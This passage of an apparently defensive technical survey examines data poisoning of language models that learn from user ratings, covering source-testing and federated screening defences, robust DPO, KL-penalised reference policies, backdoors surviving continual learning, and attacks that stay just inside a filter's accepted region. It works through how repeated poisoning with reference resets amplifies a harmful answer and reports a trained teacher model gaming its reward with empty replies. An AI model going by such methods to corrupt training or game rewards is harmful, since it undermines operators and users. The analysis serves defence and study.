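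A second version needs no trusted set. It puts half of each group's data into a training set and half into an evaluation set. When it tests a group, it removes that group's data from both sets, and a small simulation shows why. Adding 30 poisoned points to 200 legitimate ones moved a classifier's boundary from about 0 to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training set alone appeared to make the model worse, with accuracy falling from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation set still contained poisoned points that the corrupted model had classified "correctly". Removing it from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%, and the method identified the source as malicious.

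The main experiments simulated networks of sensors and used a trusted set. When each sensor supplied 50 examples and the attacker controlled 30% of the sensors, an undefended classifier was 50% accurate, no better than guessing between two classes. Testing examples individually with a calibrated version of the older method gave 51%, and testing by sensor gave 73%. A classifier trained only on the legitimate data reached 93%. But when the attacker controlled only 10% of the sensors, testing by sensor gave 83%, slightly worse than the 86% with no defence. Wrongly discarding a group hurts accuracy because it removes all the group's honest data.

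In these experiments, a compromised sensor sent only poisoned data and an honest one sent none, so they do not test an attacker who mixes poisoned and honest data to build up trust. Baracaldo and colleagues also assume that the sources act independently, and leave collusion to future work. The operator retrains the classifier on the data that remains, which produces new weights. Training a large language model once for every account would be impossible, so an operator would need to sort accounts into broad groups and run the tests on a small stand-in model.

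### Screening updates from many devices

A server in federated learning can screen the updates it receives from devices, called clients. *BayBFed* (Kumari, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) used Bayesian nonparametric clustering, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance, to detect updates that contain a backdoor.

The server keeps a summary of each client's updates and revises it every round with a formula from the Beta process, which extends the Beta distribution to many quantities at once. The formula comes from a model of yes-or-no outcomes, but weights are real numbers, so the result is closer to a running summary than a true posterior. The server then uses this summary to build a probability distribution for the client's latest update.

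It then uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare that distribution with those of the existing clusters and of a possible new one. This step adapts the Chinese restaurant process, in which each arriving customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The server rejects an update if its largest divergence from any cluster is above the average for that round. It also rejects updates whose values match exactly, as those of malicious updates often did.

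Kumari and colleagues tested BayBFed mainly against constrain-and-scale attacks, in which malicious clients train their updates to resemble honest ones and then enlarge them. The datasets contained photographs, handwritten digits, clothing, Reddit posts and network traffic from household devices. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 43% to 100% of the inputs containing the trigger. BayBFed reduced this success rate to zero on four datasets and 2% on the fifth, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. FLAME, an older defence, also reduced the rate to zero on the three datasets where they compared the two, and was at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than BayBFed.

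BayBFed did less well against edge-case attacks, which plant backdoors in unusual inputs. It cut the backdoor's success rate on photographs from 33% to 4%, but ordinary accuracy also fell from 88% to 83%.

The test against an adaptive attacker is weaker than it first appears. The attacker's training objective was

α × (error on the backdoor and the ordinary task) + (1 − α) × (deviation from the server's summary of honest updates).

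The server caught every malicious update at α = 0.5. At α = 0, the attacker's objective gives no weight to the backdoor. The server then missed all ten malicious updates and rejected three of the 20 honest ones, but the backdoor never worked. Kumari and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, although the attacker was not trying to plant a backdoor. An attack that worked and escaped detection would most likely need an α between 0 and 0.5, and they tested no values in that range.

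The rule also has a problem when nobody is attacking, because some honest updates will almost always have above-average divergence. Like most defences of its kind, BayBFed assumes the attacker controls less than half the clients.

The updates that BayBFed accepts change the shared model's weights. A chatbot's users send words and ratings rather than updates, so the method doesn't apply to them directly. An operator could compute an update from each group of users and compare the results, but nobody has shown that BayBFed would work that way on a large language model.

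### When the ratings have no names attached

Some operators delete users' identities, and many public preference datasets never included them. Without identities, a filter can use only the ratings. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses some of the preferences between answers in a DPO dataset.

They study a log-linear model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, z the model's current score for the pair, and β the same kind of constant as in KTO. The pair's gradient is

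β(σ(z) − 1)v.

If the attacker swaps the two answers, the gradient becomes βσ(z)v, a change of βv whatever the model's current weights. Before training starts, an operator can therefore calculate how much damage a reversed label could do, without knowing whether anyone reversed it. The potential damage is small when the two answers are nearly identical and grows as they differ more.

The basic defence, trimming, removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither method involves identifying which labels are false.

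The main experiment used 160,000 pairs derived from Reddit, and the attacker reversed 30% of them. The table shows the KL divergence of each trained model from one trained on the clean data, so lower is better. The penalty in the fourth row discourages the model from moving far from its starting weights.

| Training method | No attack | Random reversals | Largest-effect reversals | Targeted reversals |
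|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming plus penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming works very well against an attacker who reverses exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on less data, and trimming clean data by the same amount has an equally large effect. The targeted attacker picks reversals that together push the model towards a chosen goal, and trimming removed only 42% of these. It also removed many informative honest pairs, so the model ended up further from the clean one than with no defence.

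The correction for random noise did best when the reversals were random and worst when they were targeted. It assumes that a known share of the labels is wrong and compensates by pushing the model harder towards the answer each label favours. These extra pushes roughly cancel the effect of random errors, but they amplify a targeted attack.

Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test. In smaller experiments on three datasets, when the attacker reversed only 5% of the labels, every version with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than ordinary DPO did. The no-attack column also applies only if the operator knows there is no attack. An operator who trims 30% of clean data as a precaution gets a divergence of 0.018 rather than 0, or 0.007 with soft trimming.

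These defences change how training sets the weights, but the main experiments trained only 384 weights, on top of a frozen network that summarised the text. The experiments also used a fixed dataset, so the attacker couldn't react to earlier updates.

### Learning a prior from many tasks

The Beta score and the Dawid and Skene method both need someone to specify how raters behave. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead trained a model to infer the truth from corrupted rewards. An in-context reinforcement learning model reads a record of its past actions and their rewards, then chooses its next action. Its weights stay fixed during use, so poisoned rewards can affect its behaviour only through this record.

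They started with a transformer pretrained on many related tasks to predict the best action from such a record. The range of tasks acts as a prior. If honest rewards in every training task average between 0 and 1, a sudden apparent reward of 3 is more likely to come from tampering than from a lucky discovery.

Adversarial training then ran on 200 tasks at once. In each task, a separate attacker learned to alter rewards so that the model would earn less, and was penalized for exceeding a budget. The model received the corrupted rewards, but the training procedure supplied the best action. After enough rounds, the model learned to find good actions despite the tampering.

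In one test, the model chose 500 times among five options with different average rewards. The attacker could alter 40% of the rewards. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Each row below shows a method's regret against an attacker trained to defeat that method, against random tampering, and with no attack.

| Method | Its own attacker | Random tampering | No attack |
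|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same model without adversarial training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| A standard method with extreme rewards trimmed | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The adversarially trained model did far better than the others against a trained attacker, but slightly worse against random tampering. It had learned a prior over the attacker's methods as well as the tasks, and the random changes did not fit that prior.

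These attackers added a fixed amount to the rewards for each option. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers that had access to the model's earlier actions and the true rewards for those actions. Against the adaptive attackers, the model's regret rose to 88, about the same as Thompson sampling's. Training the model against adaptive attackers from the start reduced that regret to 37, but its regret without an attack rose from about 14 to 21.

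The training also requires someone to supply the best action for every task, and an open-ended question to a chatbot may not have one. When the experimenters replaced 30% of the best actions with the second-best, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

The model's weights do not change during use, so this work does not by itself protect an update. An operator could use such a model to filter a batch of suspicious ratings, then train the main model on its conclusions. This would still depend on the real attackers resembling the simulated ones.

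### The cost of keeping track of users

A system that relies on users' records has to handle attackers who open new accounts. Under the Beta(9, 1) prior, a new account has a mean of 0.9, so an attacker who can open accounts for free never has to earn trust. A prior of Beta(1, 1) starts every account at 0.5, where a thumbs-up does not change the estimate of P(good). The account then needs eight verified honest ratings to reach 0.9. If the operator verifies 5% of ratings, that takes about 160 ratings per account, or 160,000 for a thousand fake accounts. But most honest users may never leave that many ratings, so the model would learn little from them.

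An operator can also make fake ratings more expensive by counting only ratings from paying customers, or by limiting the influence of accounts that share a payment card or an internet address. Limits on shared addresses also affect many honest users at universities and offices, where people use the same connection.

Keeping these records reduces users' privacy. The Beta score needs only two numbers per account, and the operator can delete each rating after updating them. Keeping a separate score for each topic would make it harder for users to build trust on easy questions and then use it on important ones, but it would also reveal what a person asks about and where their opinions are unusual. The Dawid and Skene method needs several people to see the same answer, which may contain details from someone's private conversation. BayBFed has to inspect each client's update separately, so it conflicts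 with encryption schemes that let the server see only the sum of all the updates.

Honest users who disagree with the majority are most at risk of unfair treatment. Suppose most users agree with the consensus 95% of the time, while a minority with different but sincere preferences agrees 70% of the time. In the Dawid and Skene calculation, a rating's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. The weight is 2.94 for the majority and 0.85 for the minority, so a minority user's rating counts for less than a third as much. On a topic where minority users agree with the consensus only 30% of the time, the algorithm counts their approval as evidence that an answer is bad.

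The calculation assumes that every answer has one correct label. That is reasonable when the question is whether a program runs, but not when it is whether a joke is funny or a reply is too blunt. An operator can avoid some of the harm from this assumption by scoring users' reliability only on questions with checkable answers, and by accepting that groups of users may want different things. But colluding accounts can pose as a group with unusual tastes, and their ratings alone may not distinguish them from a real one.

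## Using the earlier model as a prior on behaviour

A false rating that passes every check on its source can affect the model only through training. Many developers already limit how far one round of training can move the model by penalising departures from an earlier version, the reference policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with such a penalty. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using KL divergence to regularise training, though on simulated coding sessions rather than users' reactions.

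The reference policy acts as a prior because it gives every possible answer a probability before the latest rewards arrive. It is a prior on the model's behaviour rather than on users' inputs, and it does not check those inputs.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

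E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over the new model's answers and β sets the price of departing from the reference. To find the maximum, define a third policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

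β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof of a result already known in control theory.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference policy's answers given that they are inoffensive. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if others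 scored almost as high.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two failures, a reward that defines the wrong target and training that doesn't reach the right one. Poisoning changes the target, so better training only brings the model closer to what the attacker wants.

If rewards for the same prompt differ by at most R, the penalty limits the damage, because moving to the best policy multiplies the odds of any answer by at most exp(R/β). If rewards have no upper limit, the change can be arbitrarily large, just as a large enough rating could move the scalar estimate any distance. The formula also gives a false rating as much weight as an honest one unless another filter reduces it.

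### The effect of repeated poisoning

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, poisoned ratings make that answer's reward 1 higher than any other answer's, and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the harmful answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%.

If the operator keeps the same reference policy and the attacker repeats the poison, the probability is again 2% at the end of the next cycle, because the best policy depends only on the reference and the rewards. If the operator instead resets the reference to the new model, the odds rise by another factor of 22,000 and the probability reaches about 99.8%.

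| Original probability | After one cycle | After two, same reference | After two, with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.000002% | 0.05% |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a thousand | 95.7% | 95.7% | Over 99.99% |
| One in two | 99.995% | 99.995% | Over 99.99% |

The last row shows why the choice of prompt matters. If a prompt already makes the harmful answer as likely as not, one cycle is enough in that context, even with a fixed reference. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used such prompts and succeeded under training objectives that include a reference policy. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict whether the behaviour will spread to other prompts.

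The table may make unlikely answers look safer than they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a language model can give a sequence of tokens a very small probability. A particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. But an attacker rarely needs exact wording. If every answer containing a false claim earns the same reward, the relevant probability is that of all those answers combined, which may be far higher.

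In other ways, the example makes the attack look easier than it would be. Users can only rate answers they see, and the model would write a one-in-a-million answer only once in a million attempts at the prompt. A reward advantage of 1 also assumes there are no honest raters. If the attacker supplies a tenth of the ratings and the honest raters favour no answer, the advantage is only 0.1, and each cycle multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. With a fixed reference, the probability then stays below three in a million. If the reference is reset after every cycle, the probability passes one half after 14 cycles, or about three days at five hours each.

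### How strong the penalty is in practice

A small change in β makes a large difference. Halving β has the same effect as one reset followed by the same poison. At a β of 0.04, a single cycle would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to over 99.99%.

Published coefficients vary widely. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses 0.1 with a frozen reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in some experiments and 0.001 in others, and *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001. These values can't be used directly in the formula, because training methods often rescale the rewards and may stop well before reaching the best policy. Still, a coefficient of 0.0001 probably offers little protection by itself.

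Some developers remove the penalty altogether. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty discourages a model from exploring new ways to reason. According to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the penalty matters when a learned reward model supplies the rewards, because that model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. The paper suggests that other training may not need the penalty. A loop that learns from users is closer to the learned-reward case, since its rewards are also an imperfect guide to quality.

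Removing the penalty can cause harm that appears only later. In *APO* (2025), a model that works with images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but later forgot earlier knowledge and got worse. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a chosen KL divergence. Short training runs may therefore still give some protection to an operator who doesn't use a penalty.

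An operator could also use the KL divergence as an alarm, but the average over all prompts would miss a targeted attack. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to nearly 100% adds about 0.69 to the divergence on that prompt. If only one prompt in a million concerns the targeted subject, the average rises by less than a millionth. The variance of one common estimator also grows drastically as two models diverge, which is when an alarm is most useful, and Cursor rejected the estimator for this variance.

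### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference limits legitimate learning as much as poisoning. If a better answer starts with a probability of one in a million, a reward advantage of 1 with β at 0.1 can raise it to only about 2%. The operator can lower β or move the reference, but either change also helps an attacker.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue for moving the reference model. They construct a problem in which the original model finds the best answer at least one time in six, but a basic reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed reference can still take exponentially long to get close to the highest reward. Early in training, the model shifts towards good but suboptimal answers. The best answer then becomes so rare that it hardly affects the updates, although the average reward is still rising.

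Regularly resetting the reference avoids this. If every cycle reaches its best policy exactly, the model after t cycles is proportional to

π₀(y) exp(t r(y)/β),

and its average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β log(C)/t, where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best answer. With C equal to 6 and β to 0.1, the shortfall after ten cycles is at most 0.018. Huang and colleagues also prove a similar result for cycles that are only approximately optimal.

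The theorem concerns optimisation, not security, and "best" means only that an answer earns the highest reward. If poisoned ratings give a harmful answer the highest reward in every cycle, the theorem shows that the model will come to favour it. Ten resets at a β of 0.1 allow as much change as one update at a β of 0.01.

Developers already use moving references, and Huang and colleagues give DeepSeek's training as an example. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tests two versions for preference training. One moves the reference a little towards the current model at every step, and the other replaces it with the current model at regular intervals. Ordinary DPO, which keeps the reference fixed, raised the probability of answers that differed from those in the training data, while the moving versions lowered it. A moving reference can therefore prevent some unwanted changes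 when the preferences are honest.

Recovery from an attack also depends on the reference. If the poisoning stops, the best policy under a fixed reference returns to its original behaviour. If the reference has been reset, the harmful answer starts the next cycle at 2% and stays there unless honest ratings push it down. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found something similar when it varied the starting model for each round of training. Restarting from the original model was robust but limited what the model could learn, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early mistakes.

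An operator can combine the two approaches by penalising departures from both the latest model and an old, trusted one. If each penalty has a β of 0.1, the first poisoned cycle raises the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to only about 0.015%. If the poisoning continues, the probability approaches 2.2% without exceeding it, because the old model stays fixed. The same limit applies to legitimate improvements, so the operator would occasionally have to replace the old model with a newer, carefully tested one.

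### Priors on the weights themselves

Continual learning is the study of models that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Some of its methods put the prior on the model's weights instead of its answers. If D_A is the earlier data and D_B the new data, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant.

The posterior from the old data becomes the prior for the new data. *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (2019) calls methods that do this "prior-focused".

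**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) approximates the old posterior with a normal distribution centred on the old weights, θ*. Training then minimises

loss on new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was for the old data, and λ sets the overall strength of the prior. The model can change unimportant weights freely but pays heavily for changing important ones. EWC stores only an old value and an importance for each weight, so it avoids the enormous covariance matrix of a full Kalman filter.

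In the running example, the prior variance of 0.25 gives an importance of 4. With λ equal to 1, the new estimate minimises ½(y − θ)² + 2θ², so θ = 0.2y. This is the ordinary Bayesian update, so EWC gives no more protection against extreme ratings than that update does.

**Variational continual learning** (VCL) keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights, q, and updates it by maximising

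E_q[log p(D_t | θ)] − KL(q_t‖q_{t−1}).

This has the same form as the penalised reward with β equal to 1, but the divergence is between distributions over weights. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) reports that VCL does no better than ordinary gradient descent when all tasks share one output layer, and suggests that the approximate posterior may be the reason.

Experiments with poisoned data show that a prior on the weights is not a reliable defence. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) planted backdoors in models trained with EWC, which let an attacker lower their accuracy on a chosen task at will. The paper attributes this to how EWC retains information between tasks. Once a model has learned a backdoor, EWC can treat the weights that produce it as important and protect them during later training.

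*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extended the attack to other methods that restrict weight changes, and to methods that train on generated copies of earlier data. Poisoning as little as 1% of a single task's data was enough for the attack to work, even if that task was unrelated to the one under attack. The models were small image classifiers, and the attacker could add altered images to the training data.

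An attacker can also use EWC to hide a backdoor. In *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024), the attacker estimates which weights matter for the model's ordinary work and mostly leaves them unchanged while adding the backdoor, so tests of ordinary accuracy are less likely to reveal it.

### When the reference is only an imitation

The penalty relies on the reference policy being a good guide to acceptable behaviour. But a language model learns mainly by predicting what people write, so the reference at best approximates people the operator would trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a penalty for departing from such an imitation can fail even if the people imitated would never misbehave.

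Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a trusted expert never gives a certain harmful answer, and an imitator gives it one time in a million. The imitator approximates the expert very closely. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised the probability of such an answer to 2%, yet the trained model's divergence from the imitator was only 0.19. Its divergence from the expert is infinite, because the expert gives the answer a probability of zero.

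The main argument has four premises:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful Bayesian imitator cannot rule out actions that the expert would never take, because it has too little evidence.
2. Reinforcement learning can find and amplify these actions.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A Bayesian imitator that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

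Cohen and colleagues also assume that the reward is imperfect and that earning nearly the maximum is therefore dangerous. An attacker who poisons the learning loop contributes to the flaws in the reward.

The proof considers an event that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about how the expert behaves, there is another that makes identical predictions until the event and then predicts that the expert will maximise reward, so past data cannot distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The KL penalty for following it is therefore at most about 14 nats, however long the model does so. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before continue to occur.

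This argument applies to total divergence over the model's lifetime, and a tight enough limit on that total would block the switch. But if an operator resets the reference every few hours, the penalty doesn't limit the total, because each reset returns the measured divergence to zero.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral served as both the reference policy and the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. The experimenters set a strict limit of 10 or 20 on the total KL divergence in each conversation, rather than using a penalty.

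The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then often did the same, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. Further silence added very little, because Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations 85% of the time at a limit of 10 and 89% at a limit of 20.

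The experiment supports the premises about unfamiliar situations and simple behaviour, but not the one about near-maximal rewards. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and it was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run. It shows that a harmful policy exists within the limit, but not that ordinary training would find it. For a deployed model, the more immediate lesson is that a modest total divergence can allow an obvious change in behaviour.

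A proposed remedy, which builds on Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently credible hypothesis about the expert. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of these credible hypotheses is true, a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the expert.

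Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a large language model. An operator could try taking the lowest probability that any of several earlier models gives an answer. If three models gave the harmful answer probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, one poisoned cycle with a β of 0.1 would raise the lowest to about 0.002%, compared with 2% for the highest. Cohen and colleagues think that a group of models may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models may not cover all the important possibilities. Versions from the same update loop would be a particularly poor choice, since they may all have learned from the same poisoned ratings.

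## Attacks that stay within what the filter accepts

An attacker who knows a filter's rule won't send inputs that violate it. The damage then depends on how far the model can be moved by inputs in the accepted region, the set that the filter lets through to the update. The stealthy regression attack used against BayesClean kept its points inconspicuous without knowledge of the defence, but an attacker who knows the defence can place every input exactly at the edge of the accepted region.

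Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when such an attacker can succeed. Their learner is a logistic regression model, which sorts examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. The model takes one gradient step for each example the filter accepts. The attacker knows the learner and the exact boundary of the accepted region.

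This attacker has been studied under two threat models. In the semi-online model, the attacker knows the whole stream of honest examples in advance, can insert up to K poisoned ones anywhere, and wants the final weights to end up close to a chosen target. In the fully online model, the attacker sees only the stream so far, can add examples only at positions fixed beforehand, and wants the model to perform badly on honest examples throughout the stream. The fully online model is closer to the situation of a malicious user, although a user rarely sees the weights.

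The learner uses one of four filters:

- **Norm:** accept any example whose list of features, treated as a vector, is no longer than a limit R.
- **Labelling oracle:** let the attacker choose the features, but have an annotator or a program supply the label. The norm limit also applies.
- **Centroid:** accept an example only if it lies within a set distance of the average for its class.
- **Slab:** apply the same kind of limit, but measure distance only along the line between the two class averages.

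The centroid and slab filters take their averages from a trusted set, so the attacker can't move the boundary.

### Why some targets are out of reach

For an example with features x and label +1, the update is

θ ← θ + ηx / (1 + exp(θ · x)),

where η is the learning rate. The number multiplying x is always positive. An example with label −1 has the same effect as one with features −x and label +1, so it can be flipped and treated in the same way. The learner can therefore only reach models that equal the starting model plus positive multiples of accepted points.

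Suppose a model has one feature, which averages 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class. After the signs of the negative examples are flipped, the honest examples all cluster around 2, and the model learns a positive weight. An attacker wants to make that weight negative. If the filter accepts examples within 1.5 of the class average, every accepted example lies between 0.5 and 3.5 after flipping and raises the weight, so no number of poisoned examples can lower it. If the filter accepts examples within 2.5, the attacker can repeatedly send an example at −0.5, which lowers the weight.

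Wang and colleagues prove the general version of both cases. An attack is easy if the flipped region contains a short line segment from the origin in the direction from the clean model to the target. The attacker then needs only about C log(λ/ε) examples, where λ is the length of the target's weight vector, ε is how close the model has to get to the target, and C depends on the filter and the learning rate. The number is logarithmic because each poisoned example closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap.

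An attack is impossible if all the flipped points fit inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no point in the direction from the starting model to the target. Any weighted average of points in a convex region also lies in that region, so adding positive multiples of accepted points can't produce the direction to the target.

The norm filter is always easy to attack, because a ball around the origin contains a short line in every direction. Reducing R only slows the attacker down, since the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/R. The centroid filter becomes easy to attack once its limit is large enough for either class's ball to include the origin, and the slab filter has a similar condition along its one line. With a labelling oracle, the result depends on whether the annotator would label the points the attacker needs the way the attacker wants.

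Between these cases, the accepted region contains points in the right direction but not near the origin, and the outcome varies widely. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants to raise a single weight from 0.5 to 1. If the attacker can choose any input, one example with a feature of about 1.63 is enough. If the attacker must use a feature of 10, it takes at least 8 examples, and with a feature of 20 it takes at least 551, because the model already classifies such examples so confidently that it hardly updates. With a feature of 2.5, the weight jumps past the target to about 1.06 and can't come back down.

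That last case counts as impossible, although a weight of 1.06 would probably satisfy an attacker who wanted 1. The impossibility results also cover only one target at a time. Suppose we add a second feature to the one-feature example, and honest users almost never activate it. A slab filter doesn't limit this feature beyond the general norm limit, so an attacker can send ordinary-looking positive examples with the second feature active. The model then learns to associate this feature with the positive class, much as it would learn a backdoor trigger, even though the filter still prevents the attacker from reversing the model.

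### How the slab filter performed

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten digits, and pictures of bags and sandals. They left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling function. In the semi-online tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream and tried to turn the model into its exact opposite.

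The norm filter was the weakest and the slab filter potentially the strongest. The slab filter could make the reversal impossible even with a limit loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the honest examples, probably because it restricts examples only in the direction that separates the classes. Honest pictures differ in most of their hundreds of pixels for reasons unrelated to their class. A centroid filter has to allow for all this variation, which can make its ball large enough to include the origin.

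The theory didn't predict the boundaries exactly. Some attacks that should have been easy made little progress against strict filters. They succeeded after the experimenters raised the learning rate from 0.01 or 0.05 to 1, so slow learning had been protecting the model in ways the filter alone did not.

In the fully online tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the examples, at random positions. The slab filter was again the most effective on every dataset, and it kept the error rate low when the attacker's share rose to 20%. Most of the best limits kept 70% or 90% of the honest examples, while stricter ones discarded too much of what the model needed to learn.

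Attacks did the most damage on film reviews and the least on breast cancer records, which have only nine features. Two constructed examples show why. In the first, there is a single feature, so every honest example teaches the model everything it needs. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example activates just one. An attacker adding poisoned examples at the same rate can spread each one thinly over 1,000 features, which keeps it within the norm limit, and undo learning faster than the honest examples can restore it. This attack almost certainly causes errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

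A deployed language model resembles the second example more than the first, since most subjects don't come up in most conversations. The favourable result for the slab filter is harder to transfer because it comes from two-class linear models with clean averages, and from attacks on overall accuracy. The paper leaves neural networks, backdoors and attacks on single inputs to future work.

### How fast an estimate can drift

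In the running example, the model is a single number, so the attacker can only push it up or down. The accepted region also moves, because the 99% test compares each rating with the current estimate rather than with a fixed average.

Suppose the gain stays at 0.2, as it does in a Kalman filter that adds 0.05 to its variance between ratings to allow for changing preferences. The test then always accepts ratings within 2.88 of the estimate. An attacker who knows the estimate can keep submitting ratings 2.88 above it, and each one raises it by 0.58, the most the filter allows. If nobody else submits ratings, the estimate reaches 5.8 after ten ratings and 6.3 after eleven. The filter now treats a rating of 6 as normal, though at the start it would have rejected it as almost certainly poison. Without the filter, one rating of 30 would have raised the estimate by 6, so the attacker now needs eleven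 ratings instead of one. An attacker who is unsure of the estimate can leave a margin by submitting ratings only 2 above it, and then needs 15.

Soft weighting slows the attack further. A single rating can then move the estimate by at most 0.22, so a shift of 6 takes 27 ratings. This assumes the prior variance stays at 0.25. In practice, ratings with low weight leave the filter with a higher variance, which raises the gain. If the filter adds 0.05 to its variance after each of these ratings, the attacker needs only about 21.

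An operator could instead assume that preferences never change. The gain then falls with every accepted rating, from 1/5 to 1/6 and so on. A shift of 6 takes nearly 40 ratings, and a shift of 12 takes more than 400. But the filter would be just as slow to follow a real change in preferences, and following such changes is usually the reason for online learning.

### When honest data stop pulling the estimate back

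Honest ratings normally pull the estimate back. To see how much they help, suppose the true preference stays at 0, honest ratings follow N(0, 1), and a random share ε of all ratings comes from the attacker, who still submits 2.88 above the current estimate m. The average movement per rating is

0.2 × [2.88ε − (1 − ε)g(m)],

where g(m) is the average pull of an honest rating y, counting those that the filter rejects as zero:

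g(m) = E[(m − y) · 1{|y − m| ≤ 2.88}].

The indicator 1{...} equals 1 when the filter accepts the rating and 0 otherwise. This calculation replaces the estimate's random fluctuations with their average, so its results are approximate.

With 10% poison, the two forces balance when the estimate is about 0.34, and more false ratings won't move it much further. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives a similar limit for a detector that learns the centre of normal data. If the attacker controls a share ν of the data, the centre's average displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν) of the accepted radius. At 10% this gives 0.32. The 0.34 here is slightly higher because the filter also rejects a few honest ratings.

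An attacker who supplies more than about 32% of the ratings can push the estimate up without limit. As the estimate rises, each accepted honest rating pulls it back harder, but the filter accepts fewer of them. The average pull peaks at about 1.35, when the estimate is near 2.03 and the filter is rejecting a fifth of honest ratings. The attacker's push exceeds this maximum when ε/(1 − ε) is greater than 1.35/2.88, which gives the 32% threshold. Above it, the filter ends up rejecting practically every honest rating as an outlier.

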